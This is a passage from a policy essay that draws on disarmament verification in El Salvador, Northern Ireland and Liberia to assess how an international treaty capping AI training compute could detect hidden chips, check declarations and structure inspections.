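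The hidden weapons could also hardly have brought the FMLN a sudden victory, though they could have supported an uprising. By May 1993 its fighters had gone home, while the government still had an army that had been seven times the size of the FMLN's force when the ceasefire began. That made it safer for the government to wait, despite its anger. This is an inference from the numbers, but it matters for AI because a hidden stock of chips might be far more dangerous than a few thousand rifles.

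The FMLN also lost the leverage it hoped to keep by hiding weapons. "We never imagined the consequences that hiding a few arms would have," said Facundo Guardado, the FPL's candidate for vice president. Serrano argues that the caches weakened the FMLN's ability to press the government over the government's breaches. A negotiator could use this argument with a state that is thinking of holding chips back as insurance, but it works only if the state expects someone to find the chips.

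### How many chips are unaccounted for

An accident revealed the Managua cache, which UN inspectors had not found. The mission had certified only the weapons it was shown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a chip agreement to be weakest at finding hidden items too. They divide its enforcement into three jobs: stopping misuse of monitored chips, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. As the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, they expect the third job to become impossible first. Inspectors would then be watching only the chips that parties chose to show them.

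Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures for the world's chips from Epoch AI, which has traced about 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

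Koopmanschap and Barten do not date the 20.2 million figure, and the stock is growing so quickly that any total is soon out of date. They also do not say whether the figure counts physical chips or H100-equivalents, which makes a large difference because newer chips are several times faster than an H100. The lack of a known owner does not mean a chip is hidden. Most of the 4.5 million probably sit in ordinary data centres whose owners have never had a reason to publish a list.

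Knowing who owns the chips also falls far short of knowing where they are. Epoch's catalogue of data centres covers sites holding only 15 percent of the chips, about three million, although it deliberately looked only for very large sites. In El Salvador, the UN knew who owned the guerrillas' weapons but not where they were.

Koopmanschap and Barten use the million unaccounted-for chips as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound seems to hold only if known owners declare all their chips. A company or government with a million registered chips could remove 20,000 from its list and claim they were broken or sold, without ever being counted among the unknown owners. The FMLN hid weapons even though it was the best-known owner of weapons in El Salvador. Inspectors would need manufacturers' sales records to check each declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the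 United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

### Where detection fails

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and has to get rid of the same amount of heat. At that size the owner usually installs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the computers fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building looks odd in satellite images, which can be taken without anyone's permission.

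The signs fade quickly as sites shrink. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and needs only the kind of packaged air conditioning found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

The limit of 10 megawatts comes from a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed every one below. But only four were below, and the largest used 3.2 megawatts, so the test shows little about sites of 5 or 8 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their figure rests on this single piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

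Electricity records are a separate source of evidence, because a cluster that trains models runs day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less power after dark. But many other customers also draw steady power, including aluminium smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines and other data centres. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at between 335 and 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A cheat could also build its own generator and never appear in a utility's records.

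The remaining methods also have gaps. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace. Eavesdropping on network traffic fails if the cluster isn't connected to the outside world. Sensors that pick up the vibration of cooling equipment can help confirm that an underground site exists, but inspectors have to place them nearby, so they must already suspect that a site is there.

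All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that an owner who tried could hide even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They say they have not studied concealment closely and that the uncertainty is large.

The FMLN's method suggests another problem that none of these instruments would solve. The group kept weapons in storage in case the deal collapsed, and a state could do the same with chips. Ten thousand chips crated in a warehouse use no power and produce no heat, and the owner would not have to expose them until it decided to train a model. A state that wanted insurance rather than a secret project would have good reason to do this. The reserve would lose value as faster chips appeared but gain value as training methods improved. To use the chips, the state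 would still need a building with enough power and cooling, so inspectors should probably watch for empty data centres as well as running ones.

Information from people may therefore be more useful than images. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend programmes to reward whistleblowers, though they expect small sites to leave fewer traces because fewer people work there. Scher and colleagues would combine tips and interviews with supply-chain records, satellite images, power data and challenge inspections, hoping that a cheat cannot defeat all of them.

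Splitting chips among many sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. If a party hides 20 sites and inspectors have an independent 10 percent chance of finding each, the probability that they find at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. These numbers are invented, but El Salvador shows how a single find can expose many other sites. After one accident in Managua, the FMLN disclosed more than a hundred caches because it decided that confessing was better than waiting for the next accident. That decision depended on the FMLN's need for legal status, and a great power would be under much less pressure to open its other sites.

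### New chips and smuggling

If no new chips leak out, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten consider preventing leaks easier than finding hidden chips, because so few companies can make AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If they could not track a factory's output, they could stop production there.

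Rifles are much harder to control at the source than chips because many countries make them, so an agreement on chips would start with an advantage.

Chips are most vulnerable to diversion in transit. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions through intermediaries in other countries. Export controls are an imperfect comparison, because a treaty would make China a party with its own chips to declare, and both governments would have an interest in stopping smuggling. But evasion of the American controls shows that chips can be diverted after the factory has recorded them. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that the fewer chips a violator needs, the easier it becomes to steal or divert them in transit.

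An agreement that only some countries joined would also leave places to hide chips. Nineteen of the FMLN's 128 caches were outside El Salvador, including the one that exploded, and UN investigators could inspect the Managua sites because the Nicaraguan government invited them. Inspectors would likewise need permission to inspect chips in a country that had not signed, but the chips' owner could use them from anywhere over a network. Scher and colleagues propose restricting non-members' access to cloud computing and blocking chip exports to them. Neither measure would affect a cluster that a member had moved to a non-member country before the deal began.

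### How much hiding could each agreement tolerate?

El Salvador's peace survived with about a quarter of the FMLN's guns hidden. A cap on training compute would have far less room for error. Suppose that parties declared 99 percent of the 20.2 million chips, treated here as H100s, and hid the other 1 percent, which is 202,000 chips. If they were linked together and ran at full speed, the breakout formula from the previous section gives these times:

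10^24 FLOP ÷ (202,000 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second) ≈ 5,000 seconds, or 1.4 hours

10^27 FLOP ÷ (202,000 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second) ≈ 5 million seconds, or 58 days

At 40 percent of full speed, the times are 3.5 hours and 145 days. A 99 percent complete declaration would be far more complete than any the UN got from the FMLN, but it would still leave enough undeclared chips to exceed either cap.

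Two hundred thousand linked chips would use about 200 megawatts, and satellites would very probably see them. A careful cheat would instead spread them over 20 sites of about 10,000 chips each, at the edge of what satellites can detect. Each site could still pass a cap of 10^24 FLOP by itself in 28 hours. Passing a cap of 10^27 FLOP would take a single site more than three years, so the sites would have to work together over long distances, which is slow and difficult.

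For each proposal, we can ask how many linked chips a party could hide and still need at least a year to reach the cap. The year is arbitrary, and a shorter warning time would allow proportionally more chips.

| Proposal | Bans training above | Hidden chips that reach the ban in one year | Share of 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 32 | 0.00016% |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 320 | 0.0016% |
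| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 32,000 | 0.16% |

Thirty-two chips fit in four standard servers. No inspectorate could promise to find them, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues cannot guarantee that nobody ever crosses 10^24 FLOP. It relies on the safety margin between that number and the danger level. If danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, the treaty could tolerate about 3,200 hidden chips, or 400 servers. Finding a stock of that size is much more realistic, but it is still a third of the size at which satellites can reliably detect a site. A single hidden site of 10,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about four months.

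Proposals with higher caps look easier to enforce because a hidden cluster of 32,000 chips is well above the smallest size satellites can detect, at least when nobody has disguised it. But these proposals have no safety margin. If danger begins at 10^26, inspectors would also have to rely on the licensing authorities to refuse permission for dangerous runs below the cap.

Both proposals also limit the speed of a cluster, which is easier to compare with what satellites can see. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit any cluster faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s, which is almost exactly the size at which detection begins to fail. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher. Both would require licences for much smaller clusters, starting at about 100 H100s for Miotti and 1,000 for Aguirre. From the air, a cluster of 100 H100s would look like a shipping container with an air conditioner.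 Licensing could work for companies that want to stay legal, but enforcing it against others would depend on sales records and informers.

The other side's ability to respond matters as much as the number of hidden chips. El Salvador's government could risk giving the FMLN a second chance because the government's own army was intact. A state that had kept 5 million monitored chips could in principle repeat a 58-day secret run in a little over two days, which should make a modest hidden stock less worrying. This speed helps only if the state discovers the run in time and has a model design ready to train. If even a short lead were decisive, the tolerable hidden stock would be close to zero.

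An agreement could still make it easier to correct a false declaration. The FMLN's second inventory added 3.6 million rounds of ammunition that the first had left out, partly because the UN let it confess without losing its place in the elections. A chip agreement could give each party a fixed period in which to declare forgotten or hidden clusters without penalty. But parties might then hold chips back on purpose, knowing that they could confess later if anyone came close to finding them. Cristiani responded to this risk by setting a deadline, saying that the government would treat any weapons it found after August 1993 as the property of common criminals.

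If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the cap and any initial tolerance for hidden chips would both have to fall at the same rate. The tolerance of 32,000 chips in the last row of the table would drop below 10,000 in a little over a year.

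## Northern Ireland: secret inspections and monitored data centres

In El Salvador, UN observers could count only what the guerrillas chose to list. The inspectors in Northern Ireland could check their counts against outside estimates, but had promised not to tell the public what they found. Companies and armies that run data centres would want a similar promise before they let inspectors see their records.

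The Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) had fought British rule in Northern Ireland for most of three decades. Under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, unionists, who want the territory to stay in the United Kingdom, would share power with Irish nationalists, including Sinn Féin, the party allied with the IRA. Peace Accords Matrix gives May 2000 as the deadline for every paramilitary group to disarm. The IRA finished disarming in September 2005, and the main loyalist groups, which fought on the unionist side, finished in 2010.

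### Legal protection for people who hand in guns

The *Agreement on Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (1997) between Britain and Ireland created the Commission (IICD) and made it independent in its work, according to the text in PA-X, a database of peace agreements. During the IRA's disarmament, its members were the Canadian general John de Chastelain, the Finnish brigadier Tauno Nieminen and the American diplomat Andrew Sens. The Commission could verify that a group had disarmed but, according to Peace Accords Matrix, could not compel any group to do so.

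Anyone who hands over an illegal gun admits to having had it, and the gun may link its owner to a killing. Britain and Ireland therefore passed laws in 1997 to stop the police from using disarmament to gather evidence. Under the *Northern Ireland Arms Decommissioning Act 1997*, prosecutors could not charge people with listed offences for anything they did under the official scheme. The same law limited the use of the weapons as evidence in court and barred whoever received them from testing them for information. Ireland's *Decommissioning Act, 1997* banned forensic tests on the weapons, any substance on them and the containers they came in. De Chastelain said the law even prevented the commissioners from noting serial numbers. These limits also harmed victims' families, because the police could not test the weapons to help solve murders.

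### Inspecting arms dumps without a list

The IRA began by agreeing, in May 2000, to open some of its arms dumps to Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, who had helped to negotiate the end of apartheid in South Africa. The two men consulted arms-control specialists first. Their *Report on the First Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps* (2000) says that they saw a substantial amount of material, including explosives, and made sure that nobody could use it without their detecting it. The report does not explain how they did this or give the number of dumps, which the Irish Times' *Arms inspectors resign* puts at two.

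On their second and third visits, in October 2000 and May 2001, Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa found that nobody had tampered with the dumps. Some unionists thought the inspections were worth little. In the British Parliament, Lord Laird asked whether the first inspection had produced a detailed list of weapons and, if not, what the point of it was (Hansard, 2000). The minister replied by repeating the inspectors' assurance.

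The inspectors could confirm only that particular weapons had not been moved, and they learned nothing about dumps the IRA had not opened. But the IRA gave up very little by allowing the inspections, since it kept its weapons, and the inspections gave it more than a year to show that it could keep a promise.

### The four acts of decommissioning

The next step was to agree on a method of disposal. In August 2001 the commissioners announced in the *Statement by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2001) that the IRA had proposed a method that met the legal requirements, but they kept it secret. The Independent reported that both governments had agreed, at de Chastelain's request, to write new regulations to fit the proposal. The Ulster Unionist Party, then the largest unionist party, rejected the announcement, and the IRA withdrew its offer within days, as the republican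 newspaper An Phoblacht reported in *IRA withdraws proposal* (2001).

The IRA returned to the plan two months later. On 23 October 2001 the commissioners watched it dispose of some arms, ammunition and explosives, and said in another IICD *Statement* (2001) that giving more details would not help the process. Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa then ended their inspections. CAIN, an archive at Ulster University, lists three more acts of decommissioning, in April 2002, October 2003 and September 2005, in its *Reports and Statements by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*.

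The last act was by far the largest and took about a week. De Chastelain and Nieminen handled every weapon to identify it, and the team counted and weighed what it received. The IICD's *Transcript of Press Conference given by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2005) records De Chastelain's description of the work to reporters the next Monday.

The commissioners then had to judge whether the IRA had handed over everything. They had confidential estimates of its arsenal, which the security forces had drawn up in September 2003. The estimates were ranges because nobody knew the exact numbers. Some weapons had gone to breakaway groups, fighters had used up ammunition in training, and some caches were lost because their keeper had died. De Chastelain said that what he had counted was consistent with the estimates. Much of the ammunition was loose and of many different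 types, which suggested that IRA members had gathered it from individuals and small hiding places. The IRA assured him that this was everything, and he believed it, though he admitted that he could not be certain.

A handover that falls within an estimated range is only weak evidence of full disarmament. If the estimate for rifles had been 800 to 1,200, the IRA could have handed over 850, matched the estimate, and still kept as many as 350. These figures are invented, because the Commission did not publish the real ones. Such a comparison can expose a party that hides most of its stock, but probably not one that keeps back a quarter, as the FMLN did with its guns.

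Alec Reid, a Catholic priest, and Harold Good, a former president of the Methodist Church in Ireland, also watched the final act. They said they were "certain, utterly certain" of the Commission's report, according to Phoblacht's *Clergymen "utterly certain" of IRA move* (2005). The journalist Brian Rowan writes in *Impossible Peace 2* that the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), by then the unionist party whose agreement mattered most, had wanted a different witness.

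### What the secrecy cost

The Commission's silence did the most visible damage in October 2003. Britain had suspended the power-sharing government a year earlier, and the parties had agreed to restore it through a sequence of announcements on a single day. Sinn Féin's president gave a speech, and the IRA carried out its third act of decommissioning. De Chastelain then told reporters that the arms were "light, medium and heavy" ordnance and that there were considerably more of them than the time before (IICD, *Statement by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*, 2003), but he gave no numbers.

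David Trimble, the leader of the Ulster Unionist Party, was due to speak next in favour of restoring the government, but he halted the sequence. In his *Statement on decommissioning*, Trimble (2003) accepted that the IRA might have destroyed a great deal, but said the Commission had left his side with less confidence than an hour earlier. He needed something he could show his voters. A spokesman had warned that the commissioners would consider their position untenable if forced to release the inventory without the IRA's consent, as Republican News reported in *De Chastelain could resign over confidentiality* (2003). A week later the Prime Minister's Office (2003) named transparency as the outstanding issue.

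The governments tried to fix this in December 2004 with a plan for two clergymen to watch the IRA destroy its remaining weapons while Nieminen photographed the process. The parties would see the photographs at the end of the month, and the public would see them once the new government was in office, writes Mark Hennessy in *IRA faces path it refused to take last December*. The IRA (2004) accepted the clergymen but refused the photographs as an act of humiliation. The DUP's leader, Ian Paisley, had not helped by saying in public that the IRA needed to be humiliated and to wear sackcloth and ashes (quoted in The Irish Times, *No time for a self-indulgent blame game*). The IRA also rejected the governments' wording of a promise to end crime.

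Doubts about the count returned in January 2006, months after the final act of decommissioning, when security sources in Northern Ireland told the commissioners that some IRA members had kept a range of arms, including handguns, apparently without their leaders' approval. The commissioners asked the Irish police and the IRA about the claim. The police said their sources knew of no retained weapons, and the IRA's leaders denied the claim after questioning their commanders. The IICD's *Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* concluded that the commission's earlier judgment stood unless contrary evidence appeared.

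The Independent Monitoring Commission, a separate body that the two governments had set up to report publicly on paramilitary activity, disagreed. Its four members said they had credible reports that the IRA had not handed over all its weapons. Moriarty and Keenan write in *De Chastelain disagrees with IMC on republican weapons* that the two bodies' reports came out on the same day. Paisley took this as proof that IRA disarmament was a charade. He still entered government with Sinn Féin in May 2007, though the quarrel over the count had never been settled.

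### What the secrecy bought

De Chastelain thought that without confidentiality there would have been no decommissioning. He was judging his own method, but the history gives him some support. The IRA rejected the plan that required photographs, and nine months later it disarmed without them. He also said he had spent years urging the IRA to be more open, because a commission that people don't believe isn't very useful.

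In 2005 he promised that the two governments would receive the inventories when the process was over. The Commission closed in 2011 without handing them over and deposited its records with the US State Department. Its final report, quoted by Northern Ireland Secretary Owen Paterson in his *Written Ministerial Statement Final Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*, said that publishing the details could encourage attacks on groups that had taken risks for peace and deter groups from handing in weapons that came to light later. The concern about deterring later handovers also supports letting parties correct their chip declarations without penalty.

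The governments can release the records whenever they think it appropriate, according to the Irish government announcement *Minister Shatter publishes the Final Report of Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (MerrionStreet). Peter Robinson, who had succeeded Paisley as DUP leader, insisted that the public had a right to know. Although Republican News is on the republican side, its *Weapons and security bodies are decommissioned* (2011) reported that a detailed account could embarrass Sinn Féin and help breakaway groups win support.

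The IRA wanted secrecy because it feared looking defeated. The number of rifles it had already destroyed was of little use to an enemy. Photographs of an AI company's racks would not embarrass the company, but it would fear losing its model weights, training methods and customers' data, and an army would fear exposing what it was working on. A chip agreement could therefore probably publish more totals than de Chastelain could, provided that inspectors never took away the contents of the computers.

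### Checks that inspectors could start with

An arms dump is also easier to monitor than a data centre. Weapons in a closed dump should sit unused, so any sign of use is a violation, but chips in a declared data centre run day and night, and inspectors have to tell permitted work from a forbidden training run.

Scher and Thiergart surveyed ways to do this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024). They assumed the cheat would be a government with plenty of money and skill, and judged that most of the methods still needed years of research. They also thought physical access could often make up for missing technology. Scher later co-wrote the draft treaty.

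Counting the chips needs no new technology. Inspectors visit the site and compare a random sample of the chips with the register. A site with 100,000 chips has about 12,500 servers of eight chips each. If the operator has secretly removed the chips from 1 percent of the servers and left the empty cases in the racks, inspectors who open 300 servers at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one empty case, because 1 − 0.99^300 is about 0.95. The missing 1,000 chips would need 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the visits would have to be frequent. Inspectors could also install cameras to show whether anyone takes chips out between visits, and put seals on servers that are not in use.

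Northern Ireland avoided the problem of serial numbers. A chip inspector needs them to match chips against manufacturers' sales records, but a Chinese company that had bought American chips in breach of US export controls would identify its supplier by declaring the numbers. The 1997 laws suggest promising that nobody may use the register to prosecute, sanction or sue the people who contribute to it. American officials would dislike such a promise, much as victims' families in Northern Ireland had reason to dislike the ban on forensic tests, but the smuggled chips would probably stay hidden without it.

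Power meters are easy to install and should separate busy chips from idle ones. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the meters could reliably distinguish training from other work if a government was trying to disguise it, though temporary access to the operator's code would help inspectors learn what each kind of work looks like.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the network. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights, whereas chips that answer users' questions only need to send out text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code.

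A rough calculation shows why it could work. Suppose a group of 128 chips writes 100,000 word fragments a second, at four bytes each, so it needs to send out 400 kilobytes a second. One full update for a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes, which would take almost six days to send at that speed. A training run needs thousands of updates. But developers can compress the updates and exchange them less often, and Scher and Thiergart list progress in such methods as one of the main difficulties for verification.

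The limit also does not restrict training inside a single group. At full speed, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months and 10^25 in two and a half years. Slow connections would therefore be much better suited to enforcing a high cap than to enforcing the draft treaty's ban at 10^24 FLOP, unless the groups were far smaller.

### Checks that need development

Inspectors could get stronger evidence by auditing the work itself. The operator would keep a log of every job its chips ran and then show that too little computing time was left over for a forbidden run. The unit would be the chip-hour, one chip working for one hour. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, and at full speed the forbidden runs would need these amounts:

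| Size of run | Chip-hours needed | Share of the site's year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 281,000 | 0.03% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 million | 0.3% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 28 million | 3.2% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 281 million | 32% |

The operator could rule out a run of 10^27 FLOP by accounting for only about two-thirds of its computing time. Ruling out a run of 10^24 would require it to account for all but 0.03 percent, which is less than three hours a year of the whole site's computing. Crashes and restarts alone could easily leave a larger gap in the log, so a treaty with a cap of 10^24 would need other checks as well.

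The operator could invent log entries, so inspectors would pick some of the logged jobs at random, rerun parts of them and compare the results. If 1 percent of the jobs were false, checking 300 this way would probably expose at least one, for the same reason as with the empty servers. The operator could commit to its records in advance by giving inspectors a digital fingerprint of each job's files, a short code that does not reveal their contents but would no longer match if anyone altered them.

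To rerun a job, however, inspectors need the operator's code, data and weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning jobs in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak. The operator would send in the files, and the centre would release only a verdict of match or no match. This verdict would resemble de Chastelain's statement that the weapons were consistent with the estimates, except that both sides could examine the building and equipment beforehand. Scher and Thiergart say such a facility would be hard to achieve, and no treaty body has one.

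The most technical option is attestation, in which the chip itself sends evidence that inspectors can check. For example, inspectors could learn a chip's rough location without entering the building by timing its replies to signed messages from several servers around the world. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal travels faster, so a chip that replies to a server within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres from that server. However, a cheat who extracted the secret key that the chip uses to sign its answers could make another device answer for a chip that had moved.

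Some Nvidia chips already have a secure mode that runs only code two parties have both approved and keeps each party's data hidden from the other. It could let one country test another's model without seeing the weights, but Scher and Thiergart doubt the protection would hold against a determined government. They also describe a separate secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip, record what was in its memory and control which other chips it could connect to. Tampering with its case would destroy the chip. They thought one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. This would be the closest equivalent to Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa's assurance that nobody could use the weapons undetected, but a government would first have to let foreign-approved hardware into its most sensitive data centres.

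None of these methods covers everything that matters. Scher and Thiergart focus on the first and largest stage of training, but accept that an agreement may later have to cover further training and everyday use of finished models. Like Koopmanschap and Barten, they also favour whistleblower programmes.

### Neutral inspectors or rivals

Paterson credited the Commission's independence with winning the confidence of the paramilitary groups, who were very unlikely to have let British soldiers count their weapons. Unionists trusted it much less. De Chastelain understood why people who had suffered in the conflict might question taking the word of "these three foreigners". In an agreement between the United States and China, each government would be inspected, like the paramilitaries, and would rely on inspections of the other side, like the unionists. It would want neutral inspectors in its own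 data centres and its own people in the other's.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on inspectors from the two rivals. A Chinese engineer who has opened the servers in Texas can convince Beijing in a way that a neutral inspector, such as a Finnish brigadier, could not. But the engineer could also be a spy, and fear of spying by inspectors helped keep underground nuclear tests out of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty.

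Neutral inspectors have weaknesses too. People who understand large AI systems mostly work for companies with a stake in the outcome, and either power could pressure experts from smaller countries. Each government would also worry that a neutral team might leak its secrets to the other.

A sensible compromise would divide the work by how much each task reveals. Rival inspectors could count chips, watch the cameras and check the cables, since none of this exposes a model. Neutral staff could handle the logs and the reruns, using equipment that both sides had examined. Each government could give the neutral body a confidential estimate of the other's chips without revealing its sources to its rival, as the security forces did for the IRA's weapons. Each side should choose its own witnesses, because the clergymen's word did little to reassure unionists who had wanted another witness.

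A separate body could then handle public reporting. Britain appointed two members of the Independent Monitoring Commission, Ireland appointed one, and the two governments jointly appointed a fourth nominated by the United States. The commission published reports at least every six months, and neither government could delay them, according to the Independent Monitoring Commission (2011). It cost about £860,000 a year. Its disagreement with de Chastelain in 2006 was embarrassing, but because it had published bad news about the IRA, it was more believable when it reported that the IRA's leaders had chosen politics over violence. Under the draft treaty, by contrast, the United States or China could try to use its veto on the council to block a report that embarrassed it.

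## Liberia: paying for guns and paying for chips

The IRA was not paid for its weapons, but in Liberia the UN offered each fighter $300. It planned for about 38,000 people, but some 103,000 enrolled and handed in about 28,000 guns. An agreement that took AI chips away from companies would also have to decide what to pay for them, and Liberia shows how an attractive payment can go wrong when the rules are loose.

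### Riots at the first camp

Liberia's second civil war ended in August 2003, when President Charles Taylor went into exile and the government made peace with two rebel groups. A new UN mission began to disarm all sides. Fighters were to spend two to three weeks in a camp, receive $150 when they left and collect another $150 later. The money was meant to support them until training courses began and make them less dependent on their old commanders.

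Nichols worked for the programme from mid-2004. In *Armed and Aimless* (2005), a book about armed groups in West Africa, he writes that the figure of 38,000 was a best guess, because the armed groups never gave the UN full lists of their members.

The mission had fewer than half of its authorised 15,000 peacekeepers when it opened its first camp, Scheiffelin, near the capital Monrovia, on 7 December 2003. Staff expected 250 fighters that day, and more than 1,000 came. At nightfall 500 of them were still queuing outside with their weapons, short of food and water. Many had believed they would get $150 as soon as they gave up a gun. Fighters took over the camp, drove back to Monrovia waving their weapons and set up roadblocks, and nine people died in two days of rioting. *Liberia's disarmament process* (2003), from the UN refugee agency UNHCR, also reported looting of humanitarian supplies.

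To calm things down, the mission paid $75 on the spot, and some people came back for a second payment. About 13,000 people disarmed before the mission suspended the programme on 27 December, and officials estimated from the paperwork that at least 3,000 of them had done so twice. The mission had issued a form for each weapon and kept a copy, but each person could use only one form when the programme resumed, so thousands of the mission's copies went unclaimed. By February 2004 the mission had dropped the instant payment, according to Peace Accords Matrix.

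### What counted as proof

The programme restarted in April 2004 and ran until the end of October. A man could enrol by handing in a working weapon or ammunition.

| What people handed in | How many people it admitted |
|---|---|
| Rifle or pistol | 1 |
| Belt-fed machine gun | 2 |
| Heavy mortar or howitzer | 6 |
| Two hand grenades | 1 |
| 150 rounds of ammunition | 1 |

Women and children who had lived with the armed groups, for instance as cooks or wives, could enrol with nothing.

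By November 2004 the mission had processed 102,193 people and collected 27,804 weapons. Of the 33,241 women and children, 19,350 brought neither a weapon nor ammunition. The other 83,000 or so people had to bring one or the other, and only about a third of them can have qualified with a gun. Most of the rest probably qualified with ammunition. The mission collected 7.1 million rounds, enough to admit 47,500 people at 150 rounds each.

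Military observers were supposed to filter out civilians by asking applicants to take a gun apart or name its ammunition. The observers had no standard questions and worked through interpreters. One UN official told Nichols that women were going to night schools to learn to handle weapons before they applied. Another official guessed that at most 60,000 of those who enrolled were genuine.

The price explains much of this. A weapon or batch of ammunition that would get someone into the programme cost $30 to $50 on the local market and brought in $300. At the Harper site, commanders disarmed their men in advance and gave the weapons to people from whom they could easily recover the money. Some real fighters, left with nothing to hand in, clashed with their commanders and demanded their guns back, without success. According to Human Rights Watch's *Problems in the Disarmament Programs in Sierra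 Leone and Liberia*, the commanders could do this because the UN, anxious to get guns off the streets before the camps were ready, had let them take charge of the weapons.

The offer also attracted people in neighbouring countries. At least two people in Guinea sold ammunition for use in Liberia, and soldiers in Sierra Leone were caught trying to steal grenades from an armoury to sell to Liberians who wanted to enrol. In June 2004 police in Sierra Leone stopped a truck of young men who said they were footballers on their way to a match. Police later questioned 38 of them, and several admitted that a former rebel had recruited them to disarm in Liberia and share the profit.

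Weapons also moved the other way. Côte d'Ivoire had promised its own fighters $900 each, three times Liberia's rate, and some Liberians kept their guns, hoping to cash them in there. Aid workers told Human Rights Watch that the prospect of payment had even led children who had never fought to join an armed group in Côte d'Ivoire, so payments meant to reduce the number of fighters were adding to it.

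### What the money bought

Each person who enrolled was due $300. The program expected 38,000 people and 103,019 enrolled, which raised the total from about $11 million to about $31 million. The $31 million came to about $1,100 for each of the 28,222 working weapons that the mission had collected by January 2005, though the mission also got the ammunition, and the payments were partly support for civilian life. Officials cut the stay in camp to five days and the total budget per person from $1,400 to under $800. Late in 2004 they feared that 47,000 people would get no training. Donors and the UN eventually closed most of that gap, and about 98,000 people had joined a reintegration course by 2009, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Reintegration*.

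The programme still destroyed a large share of Liberia's guns. The UN knew of six arms shipments that had reached Taylor's government from the former Yugoslavia in 2002, including 5,000 automatic rifles with consecutive serial numbers. By October 2004 fighters had handed in 3,175 of those rifles, or 64 percent, and 184 of 200 missile launchers. If they had handed in the same share of all weapons, about 14,000 were still missing then. Nichols calls this calculation exceptionally crude. Faction leaders may have known that the UN was tracking these shipments and given them up first, in which case the share of all weapons handed in would be lower.

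Chip inspectors could use the same method with much better data, because they could use manufacturers' sales records to calculate what share of each batch of chips had turned up. The bias would remain, because a cheat would declare the chips that inspectors could trace and hide those that had passed through several dealers.

The Liberian forms had simpler faults. Observers wrote a "1" for a heavy mortar and a "7" for an AK-47, and clerks who misread 7s as 1s recorded far too many mortars. Fighters often brought in a mortar's tube, tripod and base plate separately, and each part was recorded as a weapon. Officials eventually ignored the forms and relied on a physical count. A chip register could go wrong in a similar way if one owner listed servers and another listed the eight chips in each.

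The factions handed in few of the heavy weapons they had used to besiege Monrovia, although their leaders had promised to surrender them. More than 3,000 of the weapons collected were shotguns so poor that some UN officials doubted anyone had fought with them. A flat payment brought in the weapons that owners valued least. The factions kept some of the weapons they would need if the war restarted, much as the FMLN had in El Salvador.

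### Paying later instead of at once

Liberia also produced one of the few randomised trials with former fighters. In *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?*, Blattman and Annan (2016) studied about 1,100 men, many of them ex-fighters who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. A charity offered farm training, counselling and start-up supplies such as tools and seeds to men chosen by lottery, and the researchers compared them with the men who were not chosen.

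Fourteen months after the programme ended, men who had accepted the offer did more farm work, earned more from it and spent fewer hours on illegal work, though they didn't stop it altogether. By then war had broken out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, where both sides were looking for Liberian mercenaries. Men who had been in the programme were less interested in going to fight there. Training without the supplies seemed to do little.

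The men who cut back most on illegal and mercenary work were those who never received their supplies and were waiting for a later cash payment instead. A likely reason is that they had to stay around to collect the money, whereas men who had already spent their grants lost nothing by crossing the border. The delay seems to have come from delivery problems rather than the lottery, so this evidence is weaker than the main comparison.

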